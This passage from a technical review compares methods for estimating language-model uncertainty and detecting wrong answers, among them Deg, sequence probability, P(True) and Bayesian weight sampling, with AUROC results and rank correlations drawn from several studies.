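A gap of 0.255 means a threshold meant to catch 70 percent of wrong answers might catch only about 45 percent. The two trained predictors did well when the threshold was set on the same dataset but had large errors when it was set on GSM8K's mathematics problems. On GPT-4o mini, LARS's error reached 0.289. The experiment changed the questions and kept the model fixed, so it doesn't measure the effect of a model update.

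*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence about model updates. It ranks 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks with three older open models and compares the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When the model changed and the task stayed the same, tau was 0.71 for long factual answers and 0.66 for short ones, but only 0.34 for answers based on a supplied document and 0.30 for refusing questions about things that don't exist. When the task changed and the model stayed the same, tau was between 0.09 and 0.13.

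A provider therefore can't assume that the best score for the old model will still be the best after an update, particularly for document-based answers. The three models come from two companies and probably differ more than successive versions of one model do, so a small update may change the ranking of the scores less. For a customer, reusing a score on a new task seems riskier than reusing it with a new model.

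### Results without changing the model

The June 2026 tests in *The Origins of Stochasticity* covered 21 methods, including five designed for written reasoning. Deg and a closely related method, EigV, ranked best overall. Deg samples several answers, measures the similarity of every pair, including each answer paired with itself, and subtracts the average from 1 to get the uncertainty. If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, with a similarity of 1 within groups and 0 between them, the average is (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 0.46, so the uncertainty is 0.54.

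The overall ranking does not show the large differences between models. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA when the models answered without written reasoning.

| Model | Deg | Sequence probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
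| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | Not tested | Not tested |

Deg was much better than the other two methods on the Llama models but worse on the larger Qwen model. On DeepSeek-V3, by far the strongest of the five, it was only slightly better than chance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, its AUROC for DeepSeek-V3 was 0.41, so correct programs tended to get higher uncertainty than wrong ones. The overall ranking didn't include DeepSeek-V3. The weak result on trivia may be because a stronger model more often repeats the same mistake in every sample, which measuring agreement can't reveal. Deg's lead on models with at most 4 billion parameters therefore gives little reason to expect good results on a current commercial model.

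Deg worked much better when models reasoned in writing before answering. On GSM8K, its AUROC for the smallest Qwen model rose from 0.46 to 0.88. Sequence probability dropped ten places in the overall ranking, perhaps because the wording of a long chain of reasoning varies for reasons unrelated to the answer. Deg is therefore the more useful signal for reasoning models, but it requires generating ten long answers.

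Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that a single answer can be enough to estimate a model's uncertainty. They generate the answer by taking the most likely token at every step, then use its negative log-likelihood as the uncertainty score. They report that this score matched or exceeded established methods that need several samples. They advise against correcting it for length, because the corrected value no longer approximates the probability of the most likely answer. Agnimo and colleagues' results partly support the single-answer approach. In their results, plain sequence probability ranked answers much like two more complex scores (correlations of at least 0.78), one of which requires extra samples.

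But no score worked well for every model and task. When the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered from supplied documents, the length of the answer detected unsupported statements with an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 scores. Scores that measure distance from a Gaussian fitted to an already trained model's hidden states did especially badly. Two of them were among the five worst in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. DDU uses a similar density but first trains the network to preserve distances, and these results suggest that this step should not be skipped. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a false answer does not necessarily produce unusual hidden states in the model that wrote it.

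Methods that don't change the weights are also sensitive to the prompt. Bakman and colleagues found that typing errors and earlier conversation usually did little harm, but an instruction to answer confidently and avoid hesitation made many uncertainty scores worse, especially those based on GPT-4o mini's token probabilities. They designed the instruction as an attack, but a company might give its customer-service assistant a similar one for style. Scores based on agreement among sampled answers were less affected. Averaging several scores also improved results, but required computing all of them.

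None of these studies compares sampled answers with Bayesian adapters on the same free-form questions. They show that scores from an unchanged model are easier to deploy, but not whether drawing weights would detect more errors.

### The case for changing the model

There is a theoretical argument for drawing weights despite the extra work. Aichberger and colleagues split the total uncertainty of a model into a part that comes from its own probabilities and a part that depends on what other plausible weight settings predict. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4. If every plausible weight setting favours A, the total is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If half of them favour B, the total is

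$$1 - (0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4) = 0.5.$$

The additional 0.1 is the epistemic part. Someone who sees only the model's probabilities gets 0.4 in both cases, however many answers they sample. Aichberger and colleagues call this 0.4 aleatoric, but it measures the spread of the model's own probabilities, which may differ from the true ones. They omit the epistemic part from their practical method because estimating it requires averaging over all plausible weights.

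*Position* argues that this information improves decisions, for instance by showing when to wait for more data. Before any further tosses of the two coins from earlier, a guess about the next toss of either coin has a 50 percent chance of being right. Someone who first learned each coin's true chance of heads could expect to guess right 69 percent of the time for coin A, but only 53 percent for coin B. Similarly, a language model should look up the age of a village church, but looking up which chamber of Congress to name would not help it.

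*Position* also points out that Bayesian methods can use prior knowledge when data are scarce and can update as new evidence arrives. As an example of overconfidence, it shows two chat assistants in January 2024 giving confident but wrong answers about a chemical notation for sulfuric acid. The example doesn't show that a Bayesian version would have done better. The paper acknowledges that proving these methods practical at modern scale is still one of the field's most important tasks. It also notes that Laplace and similar approximations can give different posteriors for the same network when it is parameterized differently, a flaw that more computing power wouldn't fix.

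The objections to changing a model are weaker for a provider that is about to train a new version anyway, because it will have to test that version whether or not the training includes an uncertainty method. Methods such as IVON and RLCR would add little to the training itself. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no company that had publicly reported using a Bayesian network in production, but they were writing in 2020, and a provider can use uncertainty scores internally without showing them to customers.

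Drawing weights, however, requires extra computation for every question. *Position* suggests posterior distillation, the approach that Nemani and colleagues used to train a one-pass copy of a slower model. A provider could also use a score that takes little computation to select the doubtful questions, and run the ten draws only on those. If the score selected 10 percent of questions, the average would be two passes per question instead of ten. But the score would probably miss confident mistakes, such as GPT-3's answer about Jay-Z's age, and the draws that might reveal them would not be run.
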